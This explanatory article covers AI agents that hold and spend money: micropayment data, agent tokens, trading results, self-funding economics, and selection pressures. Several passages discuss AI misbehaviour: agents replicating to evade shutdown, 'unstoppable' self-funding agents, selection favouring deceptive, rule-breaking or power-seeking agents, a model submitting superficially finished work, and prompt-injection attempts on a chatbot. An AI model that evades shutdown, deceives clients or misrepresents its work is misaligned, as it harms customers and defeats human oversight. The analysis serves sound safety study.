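# AI agents with their own money: how market pressures could shape their behaviour

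## How an AI agent can hold and spend money

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. An agent whose job is to write a market report might search the web, download figures, run code on them and email the result to a client. The agent's operator is the person or company that deploys it and sets its goal. Since 2025, operators have increasingly given their agents budgets. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes agents buying computing power, live web data, automated security checks of software code, and help from a more capable AI model. Other agents trade in financial markets. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes systems that turn prices, accounts and news into forecasts and send orders through the software connections of brokers and exchanges.

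An agent that handles money comes under market pressure, which here means any effect that earning or losing money has on what agents do or which agents stay in use. This pressure could lead an agent to do things nobody asked for, such as deceiving a supplier or keeping prices high alongside a rival. The strength of the pressure depends partly on how the agent gets its money and who can take it away.

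### Keys, wallets and coins

An agent can pay with an ordinary bank card, but the arrangements with the least human involvement use cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no central company in charge. Spending from an account requires its private key, a long secret number, and anyone who has the key can spend the money. A wallet is software that stores this key. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds according to fixed rules. Decentralised finance (DeFi) uses smart contracts instead of banks and brokers for trading and lending.

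Most cryptocurrencies swing in price, but a stablecoin is one whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) explains that agents mostly use stablecoins, particularly the dollar-based USDC, because they need predictable prices.

Banks open accounts for people and companies they have identified. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that blockchain users can create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification, so a program can do it too. The survey also lists irreversibility as a characteristic feature of cryptocurrency. Sellers need not worry that a buyer will reverse a charge, but Wu notes that if an agent sends money by mistake, the funds are gone, and an attacker who extracts the private key can empty the wallet. Allen and colleagues see promise in cryptocurrency's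 low fees but are not yet convinced that it is better for agents than centralised payment services. Its promoters have so far mostly shown that such payments are feasible, and Allen and colleagues ask them to measure the benefit.

### One payment, step by step

The most widely used protocol for these purchases is x402, a set of rules that lets a program pay for a web request. It is named after a status code, the three-digit number a web server returns with each reply, such as 404 for a missing page. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* traces the idea to 1997, when engineers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for a web where paying would be as routine as loading a page. Fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, and the web came to rely on advertising. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency company, revived the code in May 2025.

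Suppose an agent needs one item from a data service that charges a tenth of a cent per request. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) give the same sequence:

1. The agent's software requests the item from the seller's server.
2. The server returns code 402 together with its payment terms, including the price.
3. The agent's wallet uses the private key to sign an authorisation for that payment. No money has moved yet.
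4. The software sends the request again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A third party, the facilitator, verifies the authorisation and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The facilitator also pays the network's transaction fee, known as gas. The USDC moves to the seller, and the agent gets its data.

No step in the sequence requires a person to open an account, type a card number or approve the sum. The request and the reply with code 402 happen off the blockchain, so the public record shows only a USDC transfer that looks like any other transfer authorised in the same way. A simple script leaves the same trace as an AI agent, which makes it hard to count agents from the public record.

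### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, had processed roughly 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, had counted over 138 million. Grigera Naón reports that more than 87% of them were for less than ten cents. At that size, the fee for a card payment can exceed the price of the service. The median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment also fell, from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

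*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. It traced where the paying wallets had got their money and where the receiving wallets sent it next. In 21.2% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8% passed between linked wallets, typically ones that the same source had funded. The remaining 15% went to a recipient with no visible link to the payer.

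Some of the payment patterns do not look like commerce. Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. In the largest group of linked wallets, one funder put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to one hub. The hub sent 98% of what it received back to the funder.

Linked wallets do not prove that payments are fake, though. A company that keeps wallets for many customers and fills them all from one treasury would leave a similar trace, so Ling and colleagues call only the 21.2% "fictitious". Their stronger argument against using the number of payments as evidence of adoption is that it can be inflated almost for free, because facilitators pay the gas. About $356,000 in fees would reproduce all 136.7 million payments. In dollars, at most $20.3 million was not provably fictitious,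 and $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in x402's public catalogue from a payer with no visible link to it. Genuine demand lies between those two figures, and the blockchain record cannot narrow the range.

Hodge, writing for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, estimated how much of the genuine-looking commerce involves agents. Hodge started with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, on the blockchains Base, Solana and Polygon. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. A payer passed a permissive test for being an agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. To pass a strict test, it also had to keep up this pattern for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. The share that looked like agents was 0.6% under the strict test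 and 7.5% under the permissive one, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. These figures may be too low, because an agent that buys one data feed at a fixed price behaves just like a script, and both tests exclude it.

Other totals differ mainly because the analysts count different sets of payments. Visa, working with the data company Artemis, removed the test traffic and wash activity (payments made only to create volume) that it could identify, and counted 109.6 million payments up to April 2026, worth $15.0 million. That is over five times the number of payments that Ling and colleagues could not tie to a linked group, although Visa covers more blockchains. The dollar values are closer, with $12.8 million in the study by Ling and colleagues. The August 2026 total from Bitquery, a data vendor, is $2.59 billion with one smart contract included and $317 million without it.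 That contract moves USDC from one blockchain to another and has nothing to do with agents.

So agents do buy things without human approval, but the sums are small. Even the high end of Hodge's range is about $120,000 a month.

### Three arrangements for holding money

The word "wallet" covers arrangements that leave very different amounts of control with people.

**Spending from the operator's account.** The money stays in the operator's account, and the agent may spend it within limits. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, is a strict version of this arrangement. It works with Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards, and was first available to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers who use OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots. The agent never handles the real card number, because the system substitutes a payment token. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents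 make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses the card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes, so the user may be able to reverse a bad purchase. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

**Controlling a wallet.** The operator can instead put stablecoins into a wallet for the agent and let it pay as it works. Once the agent signs a payment, the transfer goes through without human review, though Wu writes that in most deployments the operator still sets spending limits and a list of approved actions in advance. Some platforms keep custody of their customers' agent wallets and top them up from a common treasury, so the agent directs the spending but a company could still freeze the money. If an agent runs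 on a machine where it alone can use the key, no platform has custody of its wallet.

A **self-funding** agent earns enough to cover its own running costs, chiefly computing and access to a language model. An operator can stop an agent on an allowance by not refilling its wallet, but this doesn't work on an agent that funds itself. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining agents with cryptocurrency, as a possibility for researchers to assess, not something they have observed. Income alone would not make an agent unstoppable, because the agent would still run on somebody's computers, and usually on a model that a company can withdraw.

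Payment data give little sign that self-funding is common. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30 days, which Chainalysis interprets as developers paying for continuing tasks. On the selling side, Ling and colleagues matched x402's catalogue to 811 recipient addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. Many of those sellers are presumably ordinary data services, not agents, and an agent could support itself by trading instead, so the figure is better evidence of how thin this market is than of what agents can earn.

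### Four routes from money to behaviour

Money can change what agents do in four ways, and later sections test each against experiments and market data. A hypothetical agent sells market reports to other companies, and its reports sell better when it exaggerates how reliable its data are.

The operator's stated goal is the most direct influence on how the agent behaves. A model told to make as much profit as possible may infer that exaggeration would help and start doing it on the first day, before it has earned any money. The operator can at least see this cause and rewrite the instruction.

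Tuning changes the model itself. A developer trains the model further on sales pitches that led to purchases, so that it produces similar text more often. If the successful pitches were the exaggerated ones, the model learns to exaggerate, even though the developer was only trying to improve sales. The change is stored in the model's parameters, so it can remain after the model's instructions change.

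Selection can change how a group of agents behaves without changing any single agent. Suppose an operator runs fifty agents with slightly different instructions, shuts down the ones that lose money and copies the ones that profit. If exaggerating is profitable, most of the surviving agents will exaggerate after a few rounds. Running costs can have the same effect without the operator, because an agent that cannot pay for its computing stops. Selection also favours whatever the operator measures. Anyone can generate x402 traffic cheaply, so an operator who keeps the agents with the most incoming payments could end up with agents that pay themselves.

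The remaining route is adaptation to other traders. Our imaginary agent watches what rival sellers charge and adjusts its own prices. If a rival matches every price cut within minutes, cutting prices gains nothing, and both sellers may settle at a high price without exchanging a message. This can happen even if neither agent has been told to be greedy or been tuned. A developer who tests one agent alone would not see the behaviour, because it depends on the other traders in the market.

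## What agents in crypto markets do, and where their money comes from

Hodge estimates that agents spent less than $2 million through x402 in sixteen months. The people behind agents have attracted far more money by issuing agent tokens. These are cryptocurrencies named after an agent, and their prices may have little to do with the agent's work. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so it can far exceed the money buyers have paid.

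Many of these projects presented their agents as traders or fund managers. A project's token could become valuable even if its agent never made a good trade, as the best-known early case shows.

### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on the social network X. The researcher Andy Ayrey made it by further training Llama 70B, a language model anyone can download, on his conversations with Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. It posts repeatedly about the "Goatse Gospel", a mock religion named after an obscene internet meme (Lazar 2024, *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the bot about $50,000 in bitcoin.

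A few months later, in October 2024, an unknown person created a memecoin (a cryptocurrency built around a joke) called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. An X user asked the bot for a wallet address so that it could receive some of the tokens, and the bot replied with one. The bot also endorsed the coin. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* calls this an "apparently independent choice". The wallet came to hold about 1.93 million GOAT, worth just over $1 million when the price reached $0.52. The bot gained this money because people sent it tokens and the price rose as others bought, not because it traded.

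Almost everything the bot did went through Ayrey. Lazar writes that Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the bot answered, and Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* adds that he approved its posts. He also controlled the wallet. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money by putting instructions in their messages, but Lazar points out that this was pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, nevertheless introduced it as an autonomous chatbot. Ayrey's own account, in The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, is that Truth Terminal wrote all of its posts and that he put no messages into its prompts. This is compatible with Lazar's and Blockworks' accounts, since the model wrote the text while Ayrey decided what to publish and held the money. Ayrey himself owned 1.25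 million GOAT, then worth $490,000, though he said he had not traded any.

Buyers seem to have cared how independent the bot was. On 20 October it misspelled the word "groups", and some followers took this as a sign that a human was writing the posts, though language models also make spelling mistakes. By the next day GOAT had fallen nearly 60%, to $0.21, but within days it had reached $0.85. Ayrey later announced that a foundation had held the bot's wallets since early 2025, as a temporary guardian until Truth Terminal could become independent. Coinlive linked a 31% rise in GOAT over 24 hours to that announcement. The price fell when the bot seemed less independent and rose when it seemed more so, though two price moves in a volatile coin are weak evidence. An operator who holds such a token has a reason to play down human involvement.

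### Why early buyers gain from later ones

Launching an agent token is easy. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that developers had launched over 17,000 agents on Virtuals Protocol by September 2025. Virtuals is a platform on the Base blockchain for creating agents and issuing tokens in their names. It sells each new token on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as more people buy. In a simple version, a smart contract sells the tokens and uses the money it collects to buy them back, and the price falls as people sell.

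Take an invented curve on which the price of the next token, in dollars, is the number already sold divided by 1,000. The price starts at zero, reaches 10 cents after 100 sales and 30 cents after 300. Raising the number sold from *a* to *b* costs (*b*² − *a*²) / 2,000 dollars, which is the area under the price line. Ana buys the first 100 tokens for $5, Ben buys the next 100 for $15, and Carla buys the next 100 for $25. The contract now holds $45. Ana sells first, then Ben, then Carla:

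| Buyer | Paid | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $5 | $25 | +$20 |
| Ben | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| Carla | $25 | $5 | −$20 |

Ana's gain equals Carla's loss. If they had sold in the reverse order, all three would have got their money back. An early buyer therefore profits only if others buy after her and she sells before they do. The formula does not include the agent's work, so Ana would have made the same $20 if the agent had never traded.

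Buyers of newly launched agent tokens on Virtuals pay in the platform's own token, VIRTUAL. Once an agent token reaches a set market value, it moves to Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. Holders there trade against a shared pool of tokens, at prices that still depend on demand. Unless the project pays holders from its earnings, the money they get when they sell comes from other traders.

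### Who places the trades

Yu and colleagues tried to establish how many agents trade by themselves. They started with more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that market databases tagged as AI. Of these, 1,035 used DeFi, existed mainly for investment and presented themselves as using AI. The researchers then chose ten publicly accessible services, favouring the largest of each type. Only three actively traded pooled funds: Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena. Two put money into passive strategies such as staking (locking up cryptocurrency to earn a return), and five gave investment advice or simulated trades. The ten are not a random sample, so the share of all such agents that trade may not be 30%.

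Eliza runs on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. For each incoming message, ElizaOS adds information such as wallet balances and prices to the text the language model reads. The model picks from a list of available actions, and the software then updates the agent's memory. Trading is an optional plug-in, so many ElizaOS agents may be unable to trade. In interviews with Yu and colleagues, the Eliza team said that large language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said most agents on its platform had only basic connections to outside services and few could carry out advanced trades.

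Public blockchain records do not show whether an agent acted alone. The signature on a transfer proves only that someone or something used the wallet's key, so a trade approved by a person leaves the same record as one an agent makes alone. Yu and colleagues therefore could not confirm autonomous trading even at the four projects with public wallet addresses. Open-source code does not solve the problem, because it does not show which plug-ins a particular agent uses or who else has its key.

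Secure hardware can supply some of the missing evidence. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an agent running inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The hardware held the agent's login details, which the agent's developers never had access to, and produced a certificate that outsiders could check against the published code. This arrangement shows which program controls an account, but it would not rule out human direction if the program accepts instructions from outside.

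The history of Eliza shows why buyers might want such proof. The project began in October 2024 as ai16z, a play on a16z, the short name of Andreessen's firm. Its founder, Shaw Walters, presented it as an investment fund run by an AI agent. The launch notes from ai16z (2024) said that the agent would trade autonomously "in the near future". The AI was not yet running the fund when the token's market value approached $100 million, which happened within days, after Andreessen mentioned the project, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024).

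In April 2026, a token holder brought a class action against Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarises the complaint, which alleges that the defendants misrepresented the AI and cites an October 2024 news report that humans operated the agent. The allegations remain unproven because the parties settled. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Walters called the claim ridiculous but handed over the remaining treasury to settle the case because the project could not afford to fight it.

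### Who made money from agent tokens

Yu and colleagues also calculated the profits and losses of the treasuries of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain and of 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. They inferred purchases and sales from daily changes in each wallet's balance, matched each sale with the oldest unsold purchase, and valued the remaining tokens at the market price. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries had a combined profit of $34.3 million, while the token holders had a combined loss of $191.7 million. The holders' combined paper profit had earlier peaked at either $2.4 billion or $3.85 billion (Yu and colleagues give both figures).

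About 62% of the wallets lost money and 28% made a profit. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. These figures imply total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion, so most of what some holders lost matches what others gained, much as on the bonding curve. Yu and colleagues compare the pattern to the payoffs in Ponzi and pyramid schemes. They stress that they are describing how the gains were distributed, not accusing the platforms of planning it.

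The net loss of $191.7 million is a poor measure of how a typical holder fared. One project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for about $166 million of it but only about 1% of the wallets, based on multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets. The median ai16z holder lost $3.93. The method also counts gifted tokens and founders' allocations as if the wallet had bought them at that day's price. An insider who kept free tokens through the crash would appear to have lost a lot, and one who sold them immediately would appear to have gained almost nothing. So the total could be wrong in either direction, and the share going to insiders is especially uncertain.

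The treasuries' $34.3 million combines profits from past sales with price gains on tokens they still held, often small ones that would be hard to sell in quantity without pushing the price down. Most of the treasuries were tiny compared with the market value of the agents' own tokens. Axelrod's token peaked at $22.7 million, while its treasury never held more than $2,244, so buyers can hardly have been paying for the assets in the treasury. For ai16z the peaks were $2.7 billion and $23 million, a ratio of about 118 to 1. For established DeFi services such as Uniswap, the token's market value is less than the money in the service.

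Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. Firms like these benefit if investors take crypto agents seriously, so the unflattering numbers are easier to believe. The same interest is a reason for some caution when Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to an immature market rather than a flaw in the underlying model, especially since one boom and one crash are too little evidence to settle which explanation is right.

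### Whether language models trade at a profit

An agent's trading account is a better test of its skill than the price of its token. In Alpha Arena, run by the company NoF1, language models trade real money on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The money is NoF1's own, not the proceeds of a token sale, so the accounts grow only if the trades are profitable. They held $42,400 on 30 November 2025, according to Yu and colleagues. That balance doesn't show how much profit the models made without a record of deposits and withdrawals, and even a clear winner among a handful of accounts could have been lucky.

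Larger tests from 2025, several of which Yu and colleagues summarise, gave little support to the idea that general-purpose models trade well. In StockBench, most agents built on language models failed to beat buying and holding the shares in the Dow Jones index over four months. In AI-Trader, which covered US and Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, a model's general intelligence did not translate into trading ability. In another benchmark, the design of the system around the model, including its tools and memory, affected profits more than the choice of model. A study with more favourable results had several agents cooperate on a portfolio drawn from the 30 largest cryptocurrencies. They did better than single agents, though that is an easier test than beating the market.

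Models have improved greatly since then, so these results may understate what current ones can do. The broadest recent assessment is by Zhu and Cai, who reviewed public research up to 31 August 2026. They found real progress in forecasting and extracting information from text, but no general AI method that had been shown to make lasting profits after costs, across different market conditions and with substantial sums.

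A good forecast can still lose money because of what happens between the forecast and the final return. Zhu and Cai express the result of a trade roughly as follows:

net return = gross return − fees − spread − price impact − cost of delay − financing − costs specific to the market

The spread is the gap between the buying and selling prices. Price impact is the effect of a trader's own orders on the price. An agent that correctly predicts a 1% rise in a token still loses 0.1% if it pays a 0.3% fee on both the purchase and the sale and its own orders worsen its prices by 0.5% in total. Price impact is a particular problem for the agents that Yu and colleagues studied, because they all held tokens with a total market value below $10 million among their main positions. Agents with publicly known wallets also risk others trading ahead of them.

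Past performance can mislead as well. A language model tested on old market data may remember the outcome from its training text. Zhu and Cai cite research showing that such recall can look like forecasting. They also describe a celebrated machine-learning strategy whose excess return disappeared once researchers removed information that would not have been available at the time. Tests that start today and run forward avoid this problem. In one such test with household portfolios, those managed by AI were concentrated in a few investments and earned no statistically significant excess return.

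This evidence is limited, as Zhu and Cai found few audited records of AI systems trading real money, and less research on crypto than on shares. A firm with a profitable system has good reason to keep it secret, so the public record probably leaves out some successes. But better models will not necessarily bring lasting profits, since rivals can use them too and an opportunity shrinks as more traders act on it. Zhu and Cai report evidence that hedge funds using AI lost some of their early advantage as the technology spread.

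### What a token price rewards

An agent funded by its trading account gains when its trades make money after costs, while a project funded by a token gains when more people want the token. The project's founders and treasury may hold some of the token, and Yu and colleagues observe that the platforms collect fees on trading volume whether or not holders profit. Good trading might raise demand for the token, but so might a joke, a famous investor's mention or a claim that the agent is independent. The value of ai16z rose towards $100 million before its agent was managing the fund. Lazar describes memecoins as a way of putting a price on how well an idea spreads, and GOAT fits that description better than it fits any measure of investment skill.

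The two rewards would be more closely linked if holders could exchange their tokens for a share of the treasury, or if the project regularly paid them part of its trading profits. Yu and colleagues suggest both. Without such a link, an operator who wants a higher token price may gain more from a popular X account than from a better trading strategy.

It is less clear that tokens have changed what agents do. Truth Terminal was posting about the Goatse Gospel before GOAT existed, so the coin cannot have been what started those posts. The clearest effect was on people, hundreds of whom promoted their own tokens to the bot, according to Blockworks. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reports that another memecoin later overtook GOAT in the bot's wallet. Token rewards could shape an agent's behaviour if its operator picks instructions or posts with the token price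 in mind, or trains the model on the posts that draw the most engagement. The price data do not show how often operators do this.

Attention has also been an unreliable source of income. Agent tokens lost 93% of their peak value on average, while SOL, the Solana blockchain's own currency, fell 54% from its peak. In April 2026, Walters announced that Eliza Labs was shutting down, with its treasury heading towards zero and its revenue below target (ElizaOS, 2026). He declared the token dead in August, but plans to keep developing the open-source software without one.

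## Having to earn running costs, and being copied for profit

An agent without a sponsor has to find its own income, and neither trading nor agent tokens have been a dependable source. Paid work is the obvious alternative, and an agent that made a profit this way would also be worth copying.

### What an agent needs in order to pay its own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it runs on, and that plans and acts online without continuing human participation. It would work unsupervised, earn its own money, move or copy itself so that no single party could easily shut it down, and adapt when conditions change. Its overall goal stays as the developer set it, for example to keep earning revenue. Qu and colleagues divide the path from today's agents to such a system into four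 levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with software tools, using a sponsor's accounts and money | End the program or cancel its accounts |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down the machine or account it runs on, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies of itself elsewhere | Shut copies down faster than new ones start |
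| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies and code as markets and platforms change | As at level 3, against an agent that adapts to countermeasures |

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no agent has reached the top level, but they consider it possible in the near term. Most of the projects that come closest depend on issuing memecoins, so one change in a platform's rules could end their income.

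An agent reaches level 2, and becomes self-funding, when it meets a break-even condition:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

All the terms cover the same period, such as a day. Inference is the cost of running the language model. Tools are outside services the agent pays to use, and cloud is rented computing and storage. Transactions are the fees for cryptocurrency payments, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts.

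A hypothetical agent attempts one design job a day for a fee of $200, which it receives only if the client accepts the work. It spends $60 a day: $38 on inference, $4 on tools, $5 on cloud computing, $1 on transactions and $12 on retries. It breaks even if clients accept 30% of its jobs. At an acceptance rate of 40%, it earns $80 a day on average and has $20 left after expenses. At 15%, it earns an average of $30 a day, which is $30 less than it spends, so a wallet with $900 in it lasts about a month.

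Because the condition concerns averages, an agent can meet it and still run out of money. Suppose the agent with the 40% acceptance rate starts with only $120. Two rejections in a row would empty its wallet, and there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of that happening on the first two days. With $600, it could survive nine straight rejections. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a self-funding agent to keep reserves.

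### How much paid work agents can do

For evidence on earnings, Qu and colleagues use the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as animation, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Qu and colleagues cite the result from the test's release in 2025, when the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

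That figure is now well out of date. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the testers also made the conditions more generous. They raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticise the work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

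These budgets allow a rough check of the break-even condition. The average project was worth $632.60, far more than the median, because a few were very expensive. If the accepted projects had been worth the average amount, Fable 5 would have earned about $100 per attempt and Opus 4.8 about $53. Opus 4.8 would therefore have just covered its costs even if it had spent its whole $50, while Fable 5 would have lost money if it had spent $150, even though more of its attempts were accepted. Actual spending was often lower, since the testers chose limits that most projects would not reach. With only typical $200 jobs, Fable 5 would have earned about $32 per attempt and Opus 4.8 about $17.

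Real freelancing would be harder than this calculation suggests. Opus 4.8 would have disappointed eleven clients out of twelve, and few freelancers could keep an account in good standing with that record. The test also leaves out jobs that require talking to clients, and the agent does not have to find its own clients.

An agent could improve its odds by specialising. Scale AI reports that the early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Qu and colleagues accept that self-funding is too difficult in the near term, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. The agent would still have to recognise which jobs it can do, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work.

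One of the test projects shows how an agent might get paid for bad work. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude, malformed 3D model that could not have produced it. A client would have had to open the 3D file to notice the substitution. An automated judge the testers tried accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Clients who check as superficially as that judge would sometimes pay for work that only looks finished. The example does not establish that the model meant to deceive anyone, but a client who missed the substitution would pay the same amount whether or not it did.

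Newer models have since done well on some other tests of professional work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the successors to those two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A client who needs a finished product may pay nothing for a partly finished one. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that even a high score on tests like Mercor's would not mean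 that an agent could do the whole job, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

Agents' running costs vary as much as their abilities. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the newsletter Latent.Space, puts the price of using that model as an engineer at under $6 an hour, or under $144 for a 24-hour day. Qu and colleagues cite about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for a cheaper model, MiniMax M2.5. They also mention an agent that, according to a LinkedIn post, published over 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to pay for running MiniMax M2.5 all day but not GPT-6 Astra. However, this is one person's report of a single week, and Qu and colleagues don't give the agent's costs. They note that no comprehensive test measures revenue and costs together. Some agents could plausibly now cover their costs in a niche, but evidence that any can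 do so for long is still lacking.

### How profit can favour conduct that nobody chose

Even agents that depend on an operator face a version of the break-even condition, because few operators will keep paying for one that loses money. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian analysed how such pressure affects companies. He objected to the usual assumption that firms maximise profit, because a firm facing an uncertain future cannot know which action will bring the most profit. But firms that happen to make a profit survive and the others disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

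Alchian imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while only the cars on that road are still moving. Someone who knows where the stations are can predict which cars will keep going without knowing anything about the drivers' plans. If the stations had been on another road, different drivers would have got through without anyone changing their choice of road.

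The same reasoning applies to AI agents, even if they have no wish to survive. Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper, and that someone has to give them their goals. Even if that is true of every agent in a group, the group could still come to consist mostly of agents that are good at staying in business.

Biologists and economists describe such changes with the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978:

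change in a type's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

A type that grows faster than average gains share, even if every type is growing. The gain is slow while the type is rare, because it is proportional to the type's existing share.

Suppose operators copy profitable agents, so that the number of honest agents grows by 2% a day and the number of rule-breaking agents, which earn more, grows by 3%. Rule-breakers start as 1% of the total, so there are 99 honest agents for each of them. Every day the ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents is multiplied by 1.03/1.02, or about 1.0098. Rule-breakers make up half of the total once this ratio has risen 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.0098, or about 471 days. Their share rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point on the first day, but by about a quarter of a point a day when they reach half.

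If someone catches and shuts down 1% of the rule-breakers each day, their growth factor becomes 1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0197. They then grow by 1.97% a day, slightly slower than the honest agents, and the ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents takes more than six years to halve. If the daily chance of being caught is 2%, the ratio halves in about 66 days. Below about 0.97%, the rule-breakers still grow faster than the honest agents. So enforcement doesn't have to catch every offender, but a small drop in the detection rate can reverse the outcome.

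The example's growth rates could not last, since 2% a day for 471 days would multiply the honest agents more than 11,000 times. That does not affect the result, which depends only on the difference between the two types' growth rates. It would be the same if the number of honest agents stayed constant and rule-breakers grew by just under 1% a day. It is more doubtful that the difference would stay constant, because cheated customers become more careful and rule-breakers compete with each other for victims as they become common.

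Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the theory of natural selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection acts on AIs if they differ, if later versions resemble earlier ones, and if some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that all three conditions hold, and that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AIs that deceive people and gain power, because anyone who holds back for the sake of safety risks losing to a rival who does not.

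Qu and colleagues expect something similar inside a single agent. An agent that keeps adjusting its methods to raise revenue might discover that illegal work pays better, and gradually drift towards it from a harmless start. They think training a model to respect law and ethics would make this less likely but would not rule it out. Like Hendrycks's argument, this is a prediction, not an observation of self-funding agents.

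### Where the comparison with natural selection is weak

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue against Hendrycks that people decide which agents to copy, whereas no one directs evolution in nature. They compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals, in which breeders kept the docile ones. Customers and operators may likewise prefer agents that obey and behave well, so even a fiercely competitive market would not necessarily produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger would be serious if AIs reproduced without human supervision.

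But domestication works only on traits the breeder can see. An operator sees an agent's profit every day but may never learn that it lied to a supplier. An operator who dislikes lying but copies agents by profit alone could therefore end up with the same mix of agents as one who doesn't care about lying. In the numerical example, either the police or an attentive operator could be catching 1% of the rule-breakers each day.

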